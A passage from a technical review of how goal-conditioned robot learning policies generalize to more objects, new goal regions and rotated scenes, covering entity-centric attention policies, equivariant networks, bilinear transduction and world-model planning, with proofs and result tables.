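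The theorem covers only up to *M* − 1 extra objects. After training on three cubes, it therefore covers the tests with four and five cubes but not those with six and twelve. The appendix has the same limit in its lemma and proof, and the argument depends on it. The proof takes one object and divides the others into two groups. Each group plus the chosen object can total at most *M* objects, because nothing is known about the network's accuracy beyond that number. For *M* = 3, one object and two groups of two make five. More groups would cover more objects, but each group adds to the possible error in the weights, and the resulting bound grows roughly with the square of the number of objects.

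The assumption about *Q*\* is a more serious problem. With one object, the formula reduces to *v*\*, so *v*\* must be the value of the task with that object alone. Since an average cannot be lower than its lowest member, the formula never gives a task with several cubes a lower value than its hardest cube alone. But one arm usually has to move the cubes one after another, so the true value can be lower. Suppose the reward at each step is the share of cubes in place, and each cube takes ten steps. Each cube alone has a value of about 40. With six cubes, the arm places them after 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 steps, and the true value is about 26. The assumption is therefore at best an approximation for ordinary pushing, and it gets worse as the number of cubes grows.

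Haramati and colleagues note that the policy's average return fell roughly linearly as they added cubes, in line with the theorem. But a perfect arm's return would fall in much the same way, because more cubes take more time. In the example above, the perfect arm's value is about 34 with three cubes, then 31, 28 and 26 as cubes are added. The theorem also describes a single layer of attention, while the real network has several. The theorem is a reason to try attention, but the evidence that the policy generalizes comes from the experiments.

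### Learning from recorded data

The 2024 policy learned by trial and error. In *EC-Diffuser*, Qi, Haramati and colleagues (2024) tried to get the same kind of generalization from behavior cloning and found that a set-based network was not enough. When they trained the network from the trial-and-error policy by cloning on three cubes in random colors, it placed only 8% of them. They attribute this to the variety of the demonstrations. Three cubes can go to their targets in six orders, and a policy that outputs a single action may average them.

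EC-Diffuser avoids the averaging with a diffusion model, which starts from random numbers and removes noise in several steps to produce one plausible action. It generates the particles of the next few scenes along with the actions. Without the scene prediction, its success rate on a three-cube task fell from 89% to 53%.

After training on three cubes, EC-Diffuser placed 88.6% of the cubes with three on the table, 85.8% with four, 76.7% with five and 71.1% with six. If failures were independent, at 71.1% per cube the policy would place all six cubes only 13% of the time.

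Qi and colleagues also trained EC-Diffuser to turn three T-shaped blocks to given orientations and then tested it with four. The average error rose from 47 to 54 degrees (0.817 to 0.948 radians). The increase is small, but the policy was already inaccurate with three blocks, so the result is less impressive than if it had been accurate with three. Random orientations would give an average error of 90 degrees, and a policy trained on a single block had an error of only 15 degrees.

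Haramati, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning with Factored Subgoal Diffusion*, address a difficulty that comes with every extra object, namely that the goal also gets farther away. Their method, published in February 2026, trains offline on three million recorded steps with three cubes and adds waypoints to an entity-centric policy:

1. A diffusion model proposes up to 256 possible waypoints, each at most about 50 steps ahead.
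2. The value function discards those that the policy probably cannot reach.
3. The policy pursues the remaining waypoint closest to the goal, and after 25 steps the procedure starts again.

The proposed waypoints moved 1.4 of the three cubes on average. A generator without diffusion produced waypoints that moved nearly all three at once, which is harder for the policy.

This study does not give the share of cubes placed for every test, so the table allows for the number of cubes in another way. It compares the actual success rate with six cubes to the square of the rate with three, which is the rate we would expect if a policy handled six cubes as well as two independent sets of three.

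| Policy, trained on three cubes | Three cubes | Six cubes, if nothing got worse | Six cubes, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 policy, images | 83.8% | 70% | 39.8% |
| 2026 policy with waypoints, exact states | 82.5% | 68% | 25.7% |
| 2026 policy with waypoints, images | 64.3% | 41% | 9.5% |
| 2026 policy without waypoints, exact states | 51.5% | 27% | 10.5% |
| 2026 policy without waypoints, images | 25.0% | 6% | 1.5% |

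Every policy did worse than the arithmetic alone would predict. In the 2026 tests, lack of time is unlikely to explain this, because the limit rose from 1,000 steps with three cubes to 2,000 with six. Waypoints raised the success rate at every number of cubes, but it still fell as cubes were added. With exact states, the policy with waypoints kept 31% of its three-cube success rate, compared with 20% for the policy without them.

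The 2026 numbers are lower, but the 2026 policy worked under harder conditions, so they don't show that the field went backward. The 2024 policy practiced in the simulator and received a reward for any progress. The 2026 policy learned only from recorded data, with a reward only for reaching the goal. It also had to lift cubes as well as push them, and keep them in place until the end of the trial.

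### Order, crowding and contact

Set-based networks generalize best when the agent can repeat the same procedure for each object. Mambelli and colleagues suggest that an agent could reach any goal involving several objects if it were given one object and its target at a time. This works if placing one object neither disturbs nor blocks another. But the number of pairs that could interfere grows faster than the number of objects, from 3 pairs with three cubes to 15 with six and 66 with twelve.

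Crowding is the simplest problem. When the arena was full, Mambelli and colleagues often saw the chosen cube stuck between two others, where the fingers could not grip it. The arm can also undo its own work by bumping into other cubes. The hand-built controller of Zhou and colleagues sometimes knocked one cube off the table while pushing another into position.

Haramati and colleagues compared their 2024 entity-centric policy with SMORL, an older method that treats each object as a separate task, on goals where the cubes had to end up touching. Given the exact positions of three cubes, the entity-centric policy succeeded 96.3% of the time and SMORL 71.6%, so attention between the objects clearly helped. Contact remained difficult when the entity-centric policy had to locate the cubes from images, where it succeeded 71.0% of the time, compared with 91.9% for ordinary three-cube goals.

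Some tasks also have to be done in a fixed order. In another test, the arm had to push two cubes into a corridor only one cube wide. If it pushes in the front cube first, the rear cube cannot get past, and the arm cannot pull a cube out again. The entity-centric policy did far better than SMORL here as well. This task clearly violates the theorem's assumption, because once the front cube is in place, the rear cube would be easy to place if it were alone, but the arm can no longer get both cubes to their goals.

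Haramati and colleagues ran the corridor and touching-cube tests only with the number of cubes used in training. The tests show that attention can learn such interactions, but not whether a policy that has learned the order for two cubes could work out the order for three.

The 2026 study comes closer to an answer with stacking, where the lower cube has to be in place before the upper one. After training on three cubes, the policy with waypoints succeeded 43.5% of the time with three cubes and 28.8% with four. EC-Diffuser succeeded 43.8% of the time with three cubes and 1.5% with four.

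## Symmetry and equivariance

Listing the blocks in a different order doesn't change a task, and set-based networks use this symmetry. Tasks can also have spatial symmetries. If we rotate the arm, the block and the target together by half a turn, a push to the right becomes a push to the left and works just as well. An agent with this rotational symmetry built in could learn on the right half of the table and succeed on the left without any examples from there.

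### Why the best action rotates with the scene

Let *T* be a rotation around a vertical axis, and write *Ts*, *Ta* and *Tg* for the rotated state, action and goal. A counterclockwise quarter-turn, for example, changes a push to the east into a push to the north. The task is symmetric under *T* if rotating everything together changes neither the dynamics nor the reward:

*p*(*Ts*′|*Ts*,*Ta*) = *p*(*s*′|*s*,*a*) and *r*(*Ts*,*Ta*,*Tg*) = *r*(*s*,*a*,*g*).

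The optimal value *Q*\*(*s*,*a*,*g*) is then invariant, which means that it stays the same when the state, action and goal rotate together. The optimal policy has equivariance, the property that transforming the input transforms the output in the same way. If pushing east is best in the original scene, pushing north is best in the rotated one. The proof is by induction on value updates:

1. Start with an estimate *Q*₀ that is zero everywhere. Rotation does not change it.
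2. Each update computes *Q*ₖ₊₁(*s*,*a*,*g*) = *r*(*s*,*a*,*g*) + γ Σ *p*(*s*′|*s*,*a*) max *Q*ₖ(*s*′,*a*′,*g*), where the sum runs over next states *s*′ and the maximum over next actions *a*′.
3. Suppose *Q*ₖ is invariant, and apply the update to the rotated scene. Rotation is reversible, so we can write every next state as *Ts*′ and every next action as *Ta*′. The reward, the probabilities and the values *Q*ₖ are then all the same as in the original scene, so *Q*ₖ₊₁ is invariant too.
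4. Because γ is below 1, the estimates converge to *Q*\*, which is therefore invariant.
5. An action *a* has the highest value in state *s* for goal *g* exactly when *Ta* has the highest value in *Ts* for *Tg*.

*SO(2)-Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Walters and Platt, 2022) proved the result for tasks without a goal input. *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning* (Tangri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extended it by treating the state and the goal as one larger state.

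When several actions are equally good, an optimal policy may break the tie differently in different orientations. *Multi-Group Equivariant Augmentation for Reinforcement Learning in Robot Manipulation* (Lin, Rojas and Au, 2025) therefore states only that at least one optimal policy is equivariant. With mirror symmetry, that policy may have to choose at random. For example, if a wall stands exactly between the gripper and the goal, the scene is its own mirror image. A mirror-equivariant network that outputs a single action can then move the gripper only straight ahead, straight back or not at all, although the only good routes go left or right.

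### Features that shift when the scene rotates

Tangri and colleagues built rotational symmetry into a contrastive learning agent, using eight rotations in steps of 45 degrees. Their network represents its input as groups of eight numbers. Rotating the input by 45 degrees moves each number in a group one place along, and the last to the front. One way to get such a group is to apply the same small network to the input at all eight angles, because rotating the input then only changes which angle produces which number.

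One encoder turns the state and action into 64 of these groups, and another does the same for the goal. The critic, the part of the agent that estimates values, multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. For a smaller example, suppose there are four rotations and one group per encoder, the state and action give (1, 2, 0, 3), and the goal gives (2, 0, 1, 1). The value is 2 + 0 + 0 + 3 = 5. Rotating the whole scene by one step gives (3, 1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 0, 1), and the value is still 3 + 2 + 0 + 0 = 5. Rotating only the goal changes the value to 1 + 4 + 0 + 3 = 8, so the critic can still give different values to goals in different directions.

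A simpler way to make the value invariant is to replace each group with a single number, such as its maximum. But then rotating the goal alone doesn't change the value either, so goals on opposite sides of the table look the same. When Tangri and colleagues tried this, the agent needed far more data.

The actor, which chooses the action, is equivariant. When the scene rotates, the horizontal movement it chooses rotates too, while the vertical movement and the gripper's rotation and opening stay the same.

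An invariant critic should also prevent one problem with offline training. Lowering an action's value in one orientation lowers it equally in the other seven, so pessimism can't be uneven across them. Weltevrede and colleagues found that uneven pessimism was the harmful kind.

### Faster learning on familiar goals

Tangri and colleagues tested the equivariant agent on seven simulated robot tasks with exact positions and four with camera images. They compared it with the same contrastive method without symmetry and with a temporal-difference method that used hindsight relabeling. With exact positions, the equivariant agent learned faster and ended with higher success on all seven tasks. The contrastive agent without symmetry still did badly on a pushing task and a pick-and-place task after a million steps. In one block-picking task, no method learned anything from scratch, so every agent received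 five demonstrations.

The weak result was on SawyerBin, where the ordinary network did best when the critics used straight-line distance instead of the sum of products. Tangri and colleagues think this is because the goal's position hardly varies in that task, so there is little symmetry to exploit.

They also trained agents offline on small sets of demonstrations. The table shows the best success rate from each training run, averaged over four runs.

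| Task | Demonstrations | With symmetry | Without symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching (Fetch arm) | 5 | 90% | 57% |
| Reaching (Fetch arm) | 10 | 97% | 90% |
| Pushing (Fetch arm) | 10 | 36% | 28% |
| Pushing (Fetch arm) | 50 | 47% | 41% |
| Pushing (Sawyer arm) | 10 | 60% | 45% |
| Pushing (Sawyer arm) | 50 | 73% | 68% |

Symmetry helped most when data were scarce. Equivariant agents had collected the demonstrations, which may have favored the equivariant learner.

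None of these tests held out a region of goals, so they show faster learning only within the training range. Tangri and colleagues did hold out a region in one further experiment. They trained agents on pushing and pick-and-place tasks with goals in one quarter of the workspace, then tested them with goals anywhere in it. The equivariant agent did better than the ordinary one and varied less between runs, but both did worse than when they had trained on the whole workspace. The results are reported only as learning curves. The averages also understate the drop on new goals, because a quarter of the test goals came from the training region.

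In a perfectly symmetric task, the equivariant agent should do as well in the other three quarters as in the one it trained on, because quarter-turns map that quarter onto the others. Either the symmetry was imperfect or the agent learned less well even in its training quarter, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

An earlier test by Wang and colleagues gave a clearer result, though it varied the orientation of objects rather than goals. They trained agents with the objects always in one orientation, then tested them with the objects in random orientations. The equivariant agent generalized to the new orientations, but none of the ordinary agents did.

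### How far a symmetry reaches

Symmetry can supply goals outside the training support, but only those that the transformation can reach from the training data. Suppose every training path in Yang and colleagues' point task starts at the origin and ends on the upper half of the circle of radius 10. A half-turn about the origin turns a path to (6, 8) into a path to (−6, −8), and applying it to all the paths supplies the entire lower half. No rotation about the origin supplies goals on the circle of radius 20, because rotation doesn't change a point's distance from the origin.

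The valid rotations also depend on the task. The point can move at most one unit in each coordinate, so a 45-degree turn would change the legal move (1, 1) into an upward move of 1.41, which is too long. Only rotations by multiples of 90 degrees are exact symmetries.

The point task also has translation symmetry, meaning that the best action depends only on the displacement *g* − *s*. Shifting training paths can therefore produce paths to goals in the lower half and on the larger circle, but only if the training paths contain the right displacements. A path from (0, 10) back to the origin has displacement (0, −10), so shifting it down by 10 gives a path from the origin to the bottom of the small circle. A path across the small circle from (−10, 0) to (10, 0) has displacement (20, 0), so shifting it right by 10 gives a path from the origin to (20, 0).

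If every training path starts at the origin and goes up, translating the paths adds no new directions or distances. Translation symmetry also can't rule out the faulty rule that always moves the point up, because that rule gives the same action whenever *g* − *s* is the same. Half-turn symmetry can rule it out, because a half-turn reverses the required movement. For the larger circle, the agent would also need to treat a displacement of 20 like a shorter one in the same direction, as in horizon generalization.

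Symmetry would supply the missing goals in some tests of Yang and colleagues' robot benchmark but not in others. In the left-right tests, the dividing line runs through the gripper's starting position, so mirror symmetry would supply the missing half. In the near-far pushing tests, "far" means more than 15 centimetres from that position, and no reflection or rotation about it can turn a near goal into a far one. None of the methods they compared had reflection or rotation symmetry built in.

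Combining symmetries extends the range further. Hadjiloizou, Pérez-Dattari and Jaquier (2026), in *Symmetries Here and There, Combined Everywhere*, point out that a two-armed robot whose policy has only rotational symmetry can handle a rotated scene but not a mirrored one. A policy built only on the arms being interchangeable has the opposite problem. Their method can combine both symmetries with scaling, and using several symmetries together improved generalization in simulation and on a real robot. In the point task, scaling by two would turn paths to the smaller circle into paths to the larger one, though the point would need twice as many steps because of its speed limit.

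### Swapping objects

Set-based networks have a built-in symmetry under permutations of the objects together with their targets, but this symmetry also has limited reach. Permuting a three-cube scene always produces another three-cube scene, so the symmetry alone does not guarantee that an agent trained on three cubes will generalize to four.

Moving each object separately is a symmetry only while the objects don't affect one another. Hongbo Wang notes in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) that once objects interact, the generalisation guarantee covers only movements of the whole scene. The network then has to learn how the objects' arrangement matters.

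### Where the symmetry breaks

The proof assumes that everything that affects the outcome rotates together. *Equivariant Visual-Tactile Diffusion Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) explicitly assumes this for the robot, the objects, the wrist camera and the touch sensor. In practice, the base of the arm is bolted to the table, so rotating only the block and its target by 180 degrees may put the target where a joint reaches its limit. Shifting the scene may put the target beyond the table's edge.

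Gravity breaks the symmetry for rotations that tip the scene over. A cube that rests on a horizontal table slides off a vertical one, whereas rotating the scene around a vertical axis doesn't change how gravity acts on it. The camera can break the symmetry too. If it looks straight down, rotating the scene only rotates the image, but if it looks from the side, the objects also change shape in the image and hide one another. The image usually also shows the arm, which has not rotated. Equivariance still helped in the image-based tests of Tangri and colleagues, where the camera was slightly tilted, so the symmetry doesn't have to be exact to be useful.

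But even a local violation can do widespread damage. Suppose a room has a wall in one corner, and the agent's state contains only its own position and the goal. A value function that is forced to be the same in all four corners has to compromise, as if each corner were blocked a quarter of the time. Value updates then carry the error to the rest of the room. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments*, prove that the resulting error in the optimal values is at most

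(ε*ᵣ* + 2γ*V*ₘₐₓε*ₚ*)/(1 − γ),

where ε*ᵣ* and ε*ₚ* are the largest differences that averaging over the symmetry makes to the reward and to the probability of any set of next states. With γ = 0.98 and rewards up to 1, the largest possible value *V*ₘₐₓ is 50. If averaging changes the probabilities by just one percentage point somewhere, the bound is already 49. The actual error may be much smaller, but this shows that a small local violation is not automatically harmless.

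To fix this, they train two models that predict the next state, one that assumes the symmetry and one that doesn't. Where the two disagree most, the agent switches to value and policy networks that don't assume symmetry. In a grid world, strictly equivariant agents got worse fastest as the number of obstacles grew, while this partly equivariant agent kept performing well.

The robot results, all from simulation, depended on how badly the symmetry failed. When an arm had to reach a position with its gripper always pointing down, strict and partial equivariance worked about equally well. When another arm also had to match a target orientation, collisions, floor contact and awkward joint positions mattered more. Strictly equivariant agents became unstable or failed on this second task, and the partly equivariant one did best. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that when something like gravity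 breaks the symmetry everywhere, their method mostly falls back on ordinary networks and gains little.

Other methods relax the symmetry by the same amount everywhere. *EquiBim* (2026), for robots with two arms, adds a training penalty when the policy's action for a mirrored scene differs from the mirror image of its original action. The penalty works with any network and discourages departures from the symmetry without forbidding them. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, however, methods that relaxed the symmetry everywhere also failed on the harder reaching task.

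### Rotating the data instead of the network

A simpler option is to keep an ordinary network and add rotated copies of the training data. The program rotates the state, action and goal of a recorded step by the same angle and stores the result as a new example. Unlike hindsight relabeling, this can produce examples of success in a region where the block has never been, but they are correct only if the symmetry holds there.

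An ordinary network has to learn the symmetry from these copies, so it is only approximately equivariant. In 2022, Wang and colleagues found that equivariant networks still outperformed ordinary ones trained on rotated data. Hongbo Wang measured the difference with world models, which predict the next state from the current state and action. He trained them on a 90-degree range of orientations and compared their worst error in new orientations with their error in familiar ones. The ratio was 1.00 for the equivariant model and about 13 to 17 for an ordinary one in the main two- and three-dimensional tests. Training the ordinary model on data rotated through all angles reduced the ratio to between 1.06 and 1.46.

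An equivariant model applies what it has learned to new orientations, including its mistakes, so its error is constant but not necessarily small. In three dimensions, the equivariant model's error was 0.43 in every orientation, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1. The larger ordinary model fitted the familiar orientations at least as well.

On robot tasks, augmentation can compete with equivariant networks. *Pix2Act* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) represents an action as a path drawn in the camera image, so rotating both together gives a new training example. Across ten simulated tasks with 100 demonstrations each, its policy succeeded 75.2% of the time, compared with 63.1% for the best equivariant network. The policy also used a different camera setup and action format, so augmentation may explain only part of the gain. These tests did not hold out a region either.

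Lin and colleagues apply different transformations to the gripper and the object at each step, instead of only rotating the whole scene, and leave states unchanged where no such transformation is valid. In simulated manipulation tasks, this improved final performance by more than 25% over a method that rotates everything together. The method also reduced the number of demonstrations needed by over 97.5% and worked on real robots.

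Engineers can also add symmetry to an existing policy. *Eq.Bot* (2025) first brings the input into a standard orientation, which improved two existing robot systems. *MIRROR* (2026) learns from recorded data which transformations are valid, then runs a cloned policy on 16 transformed versions of the observation, transforms the actions back and averages them. This raised average success on four tasks from 80.5% to 85.1%. The same averaging with hand-designed symmetries did worse than plain cloning.

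## Describing a new goal by its difference from a known one

An agent can learn from its demonstrations how the right action changes when the goal changes. *Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for this called bilinear transduction. With this approach, engineers don't have to know which transformations leave the task unchanged, as they do when building an equivariant network.

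Suppose the training goals lie between 0 and 30 centimetres to the right of the table's center line, and the new goal is 10 centimetres to the left, at −10. The agent can treat the new goal as the known goal 0 plus a difference of −10. That difference is familiar from training, because it also leads from goal 20 to goal 10. Only the combination of the known goal and the difference is new.

### Learning from pairs of demonstrations

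For robot tasks, Netanyahu and colleagues subtract whole inputs, which contain the positions of the robot and the object as well as the goal. The procedure works like this:

1. Pick two demonstrations, A and B, at random, and the same time step in both.
2. Subtract A's input from B's.
3. Train the network to predict B's action from this difference and A's input.
4. At test time, find a demonstration whose goal differs from the new goal in roughly the way that some pair of training goals differ from each other. This demonstration is the anchor.
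5. At every step, subtract the anchor's input at that step from the current input, and predict the action from the difference and the anchor's input.

The network predicts each number in the action as an inner product of two lists of numbers, one from the difference and the other from the anchor's input. Schaul and colleagues used the same sum of products to combine a state with a goal.

### Filling in the missing corner

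Describing a new goal by its difference from a known one makes it possible to work out a combination of difference and known goal that never occurred in training. In a simple case, the gripper starts at 0 and the network only has to predict how far to move it sideways. The table's rows are differences and its columns are known goals.

| Difference | Known goal 10 | Known goal 20 | Known goal 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
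| 0 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| +10 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| −10 | 0 | 10 | ? |

In the top two rows, the last number is twice the first minus the second. If the same holds in the bottom row, the missing number is 2 × 0 − 10 = −10, which is correct. The pattern must hold if the table has rank 2, meaning that every entry is the inner product of two lists of two numbers, one for its row and one for its column. Here the lists are (difference, 1) and (1, known goal), whose inner product is the difference plus the known goal.

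The faulty rule from the point task, applied sideways, would always move the gripper right by the size of the gap. It fits all eight known entries, so the training data cannot rule it out. Limiting the rank does rule it out, because the rule puts +10 in the corner, which raises the rank to 3.

Netanyahu and colleagues prove that small errors in training lead to limited errors on new combinations under three conditions:

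- Coverage: the training data must contain the rest of the table, and the test may only combine rows and columns that appear there. A difference that never occurred in training would be a row with no entries.
- Low rank: the correct answers must be inner products of lists no longer than the network's.
- Non-degeneracy: the top-left block must vary enough to determine the rest. Without the column for goal 20, for example, any number in the corner would be compatible with rank 2.

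The bound on the mean squared error is

test error ≤ κ²(1 + 64*M*⁴/σ⁴) × training error,

provided that the training error is below σ²/4κ. Here *M* is the largest correct output, σ is small if the encodings barely vary in some direction, and κ is large if the training data cover parts of the table thinly. Since the data must cover three blocks, κ is at least 3, and *M* is never smaller than σ. The factor is therefore at least 9 × 65 = 585. The theorem shows that extrapolation is possible, but it says little about how well a particular robot will do. It also covers single predictions and not the errors that build up as a robot acts on them.

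In tests with functions of one variable, the method extrapolated well on repeating patterns but much less well on a degree-eight polynomial. Netanyahu and colleagues explain that repetition produces low rank. But the polynomial also has fairly low rank, because expanding the powers of (known input + difference) gives only nine products. Some of these products probably vary too little over the training range for the network to learn them accurately, which would be a failure of non-degeneracy.

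### The limit of one data width

If the training inputs run from 20 to 40, the differences between them run from −20 to 20. By combining a familiar input with a familiar difference, the method can describe inputs from 20 − 20 = 0 to 40 + 20 = 60. This extends the range by at most its own width on each side. In a test on a repeating function that also grows, predictions were accurate for about one width beyond the training data and then became inaccurate.

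Training examples become scarce before the goal reaches the limit of 60. A goal of 59 differs from any value in the training range by at least 19, and only inputs at opposite ends of that range differ from each other by that much. More data between 20 and 40 would make such pairs more common but would not change the limit.

In the idealized point task, the training goals lie on the upper half of a circle of radius 10. The bottom of that circle, (0, −10), equals the known goal (10, 0) plus (−10, −10), the difference between the known goals (0, 10) and (−10, 0). The bottom of the larger circle, (0, −20), cannot be described this way. All training goals have heights between 0 and 10, so adding a difference between two of them to a known goal cannot give a height below −10.

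Netanyahu and colleagues stayed within the limit in their robot tests. They trained the pushing policy on targets from 0 to 30 centimetres to one side and tested it on targets from 0 to 30 centimetres to the other. For reaching, the training and test boxes were each 40 centimetres wide and also side by side. For a simulated hand that carries a ball, the test box was one width away in two directions at once. The simulated tests in *Bilinear Flow Policy* also keep every goal coordinate within one width, so the good results in both studies don't show how well the methods work on goals farther out.

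### Results on unseen goals

The table shows the average distance in metres between the unseen target and where the gripper or object ended up. The third method receives the difference and the anchor but feeds them into an ordinary network instead of using an inner product.

| Method | Reaching | Pushing | Hand with ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.007 | 0.258 | 0.337 |
| Ordinary network | 0.036 | 0.258 | 0.331 |
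| Differences, ordinary network | 0.036 | 0.159 | 0.409 |
| Bilinear transduction | 0.007 | 0.020 | 0.147 |
| Expert | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.035 |

Bilinear transduction helped most in the pushing task. The test targets were about 0.26 metres from the object's starting point on average, and the ordinary network's error was 0.258 metres, so the object ended up about as far from the target as it began. Subtraction alone helped only a little, which suggests the inner product was essential.

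With the hand, bilinear transduction more than halved the error to 0.147 metres, but *Bilinear Flow Policy* allows only 0.1 metres for success on the same task. The advantage was much smaller when Netanyahu and colleagues first passed every network's inputs through sine functions. The hand's error was then 0.365 with bilinear transduction and 0.398 with the ordinary network.

A linear model did as well as bilinear transduction on reaching. Moving the gripper toward the goal takes a nearly linear rule, which is the same on both sides of the table. Success at reaching is therefore weak evidence for bilinear transduction, since it shows only that the rule learned in training also works for some unseen goals. The same linear model could not learn to push even to familiar targets, so results on the two tasks differ partly because the tasks require different skills.

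### Splitting the value function

Hong, Yang and Agrawal (2022), in *Bilinear Value Networks*, had already used an inner product for goals, but without subtraction. They write the value of taking action *a* in state *s* for goal *g* as

*Q*(*s*,*a*,*g*) = *f*(*s*,*a*) · φ(*s*,*g*).

The list *f* is meant to describe what the action does, and φ is meant to describe where the agent should go from its current state. If training has covered the action in that state, and the goal from that state, the product can give a sensible value even if the state, action and goal never occurred together. In Schaul and colleagues' version, φ depended only on the goal. Making φ depend on the state as well lets the direction to the goal change from place to place, for example around an obstacle.

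This addresses new combinations but not new regions, because the goal itself is an input to φ. A goal on the half of the table not used in training is as far outside φ's training range as it would be outside an ordinary network's.

Hong and colleagues tested the method by training a simulated arm on goals on one side and then on the other, or on goals near the center and then farther away. They switched off hindsight relabeling during the initial training because it could have introduced the later goals. The bilinear network adapted to the new goals faster than an ordinary one. But they measured how quickly an agent learns from practice on the new goals, while Netanyahu and colleagues measured success without any practice.

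Hong and colleagues also froze *f* and retrained only φ. If *f* contained nothing about the goal, retraining φ should have been enough. The agent still did better than the ordinary network, but clearly worse than when both parts were retrained, so the original training had not fully separated the effects of actions from the goal.

### Offline learning and later versions

In *Compositional Conservatism*, Song, Lee and Kim (2024) brought bilinear transduction to offline reinforcement learning. They split the agent's state, rather than its goal, into an anchor and a difference. To find an anchor, their method uses a learned model of the environment to run backward from recorded states into unfamiliar ones, then trains a separate policy to retrace these steps back to the recorded states. When the agent meets an unfamiliar state, this policy takes a few imagined steps toward them, and the state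 where it stops becomes the anchor.

Song and colleagues added this to four offline methods and tested them on simulated walking and hopping robots. Scores improved in 29 of 45 comparisons, and the average gain ranged from 0.3 to 4.2 points on a scale where an expert scores about 100. One method's average score rose from 61.6 to 64.0 when it used the learned policy to pick anchors, but fell to 48.4 when it picked them by comparing differences directly, using small random samples to save computation. The results show that the technique can make offline learning somewhat more robust, but they don't show whether it reaches unseen goals, because the tasks had no goal input and no held-out region.

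More recent work applies the idea beyond robots. *Known Unknowns* (2025) uses bilinear transduction to predict unusually high or low property values of materials and molecules, though it notes that the theorem may not fully apply when the outputs rather than the inputs are out of range. Ousherovitch and Wang (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks*, relate whole tasks to one another. In their example, a cannon has fired test shots at speeds from 30 to 60 and must fire at 65 to hit its target. The model starts from the known trajectory at 60 and applies the change that an extra 5 made between other shots. As with goals, this works only if the new task differs from a known one by a kind of change that occurred in training.

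*Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (2026) also uses differences, but without the inner product. Its policy compares the current state with its nearest neighbors in the data and combines the predictions from these comparisons. This improved on behavior cloning by 15–46% across the tests. However, the nearest neighbor of a distant goal may differ from it in a way not seen in training. In the tests of *Bilinear Flow Policy*, the retrieval method reached 36% of new goals with exact positions and 28% with images, no better than an ordinary policy.

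### Where subtraction stops making sense

All these methods require differences to have the same meaning everywhere. With coordinates, moving a block 10 centimetres to the left always gives a difference of −10. But subtracting one photograph from another leaves one mark where the block was and another where it is now, so the same movement gives a different result for every starting position. The training data would then contain few differences the agent could reuse. Netanyahu and colleagues call this dependence on a suitable representation a main limitation, and Song and colleagues left images to future work.

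*Bilinear Flow Policy* tries to solve the problem by subtracting features produced by a vision network pretrained on other data. The table shows average success on new goals in seven simulated settings.

| Policy | Exact positions | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43% | 30% |
| Equivariant | 78% | 42% |
| Bilinear transduction | 86% | 58% |
| Bilinear Flow Policy | 96% | 79% |

Using images instead of exact positions lowered every policy's success, although all four still reached more than 90% of familiar goals. Bilinear transduction's success fell most when the object's starting position also varied. In image-based pushing, its success on new goals was 99% with a fixed start and 57% with a varying one, compared with 100% and 94% when it had exact positions. This suggests that differences between image features are a poor substitute for differences between coordinates. In a separate comparison,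 training the vision network from scratch on the demonstrations reduced the new policy's success from 76% to 45%.

The new policy also chooses its anchors differently. Bilinear transduction follows the anchor demonstration by elapsed time, so if a real robot falls behind, the difference between the two becomes unfamiliar and the robot may freeze. The new policy looks for demonstrations at a similar stage of the task and learns which of them make good anchors. In another comparison, this raised success on new goals from 67% to 81%. The new policy can also represent several good actions, which bilinear transduction would average. Like a diffusion model, it turns random numbers into an action in steps, and the inner product sets the direction and speed of each step.

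Engineers can partly predict where this policy will fail. It tended to make larger errors on new goals when the difference from the anchor was less like the differences in training, as the coverage condition would suggest. Versions of the policy with lower error on held-out familiar examples also tended to have lower error on new goals, but this pattern did not hold for versions of the ordinary policy.

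The policy takes images of the scene as input, but its goal is still a set of coordinates. In the real-robot mug task, a separate vision system with a depth camera measured the plate's position. The policy has not been shown to work when the goal is a picture or a sentence.

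## Planning with a learned world model

A goal-conditioned policy takes the goal as an input, so an unfamiliar goal can directly disrupt its choice of action. A planner's main network is instead a world model, which predicts the result of an action and never receives the goal. To move a block to the left half of the table, the planner predicts where various pushes would take the block, measures how far each predicted position is from the target, and carries out the push predicted to bring the block closest. Every recorded step can train the model to predict what an action does, whatever goal the agent was pursuing.

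### One planning step

*Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes PLDM, a typical planner for images. An encoder *h* turns the current image into a list of numbers, *z* = *h*(*s*). A predictor *f* computes the next list from this one and an action, *z*′ = *f*(*z*,*a*), and can repeat this for as many steps as needed. The planner looks for a sequence of actions that minimizes the distance between the predicted lists and *h*(*g*), the list for the goal image. The goal therefore still passes through the encoder, which may represent an unfamiliar image badly.

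The state in the point task is just a position. Suppose the point is at (0, 0) and the goal is (3, −7). The planner compares sequences of three moves by the squared distance to the goal that would remain after each.

| Candidate moves | Predicted position | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) three times | (3, 3) | 100 |
| (1, 0) three times | (3, 0) | 49 |
| (0, −1) three times | (0, −3) | 25 |
| (1, −1) three times | (3, −3) | 16 |

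The agent picks the last sequence, makes the first move in it, and plans again from (1, −1). Replanning from the real state corrects earlier prediction errors.

With more actions and longer sequences, there are too many candidates to list. Many planners use the cross-entropy method, which draws random sequences, keeps the best-scoring ones, and draws new sequences similar to those. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, used the published settings of LeWorldModel, a recent world model for images. With these settings, the planner makes 45,000 predictions for one plan, from 300 sequences of five actions in each of 30 rounds of refinement.

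The faulty rule from the point task, which always moves the point up, can't arise here in the same form because no network turns the goal into a move. But if the training data contain no downward moves, the world model has to extrapolate to predict the effect of one.

### When a smaller distance is not progress

Singh tested LeWorldModel in a simulated pair of rooms joined by a door. It reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. Prediction error did not cause the drop, since the predictor's error 75 steps ahead was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moves.

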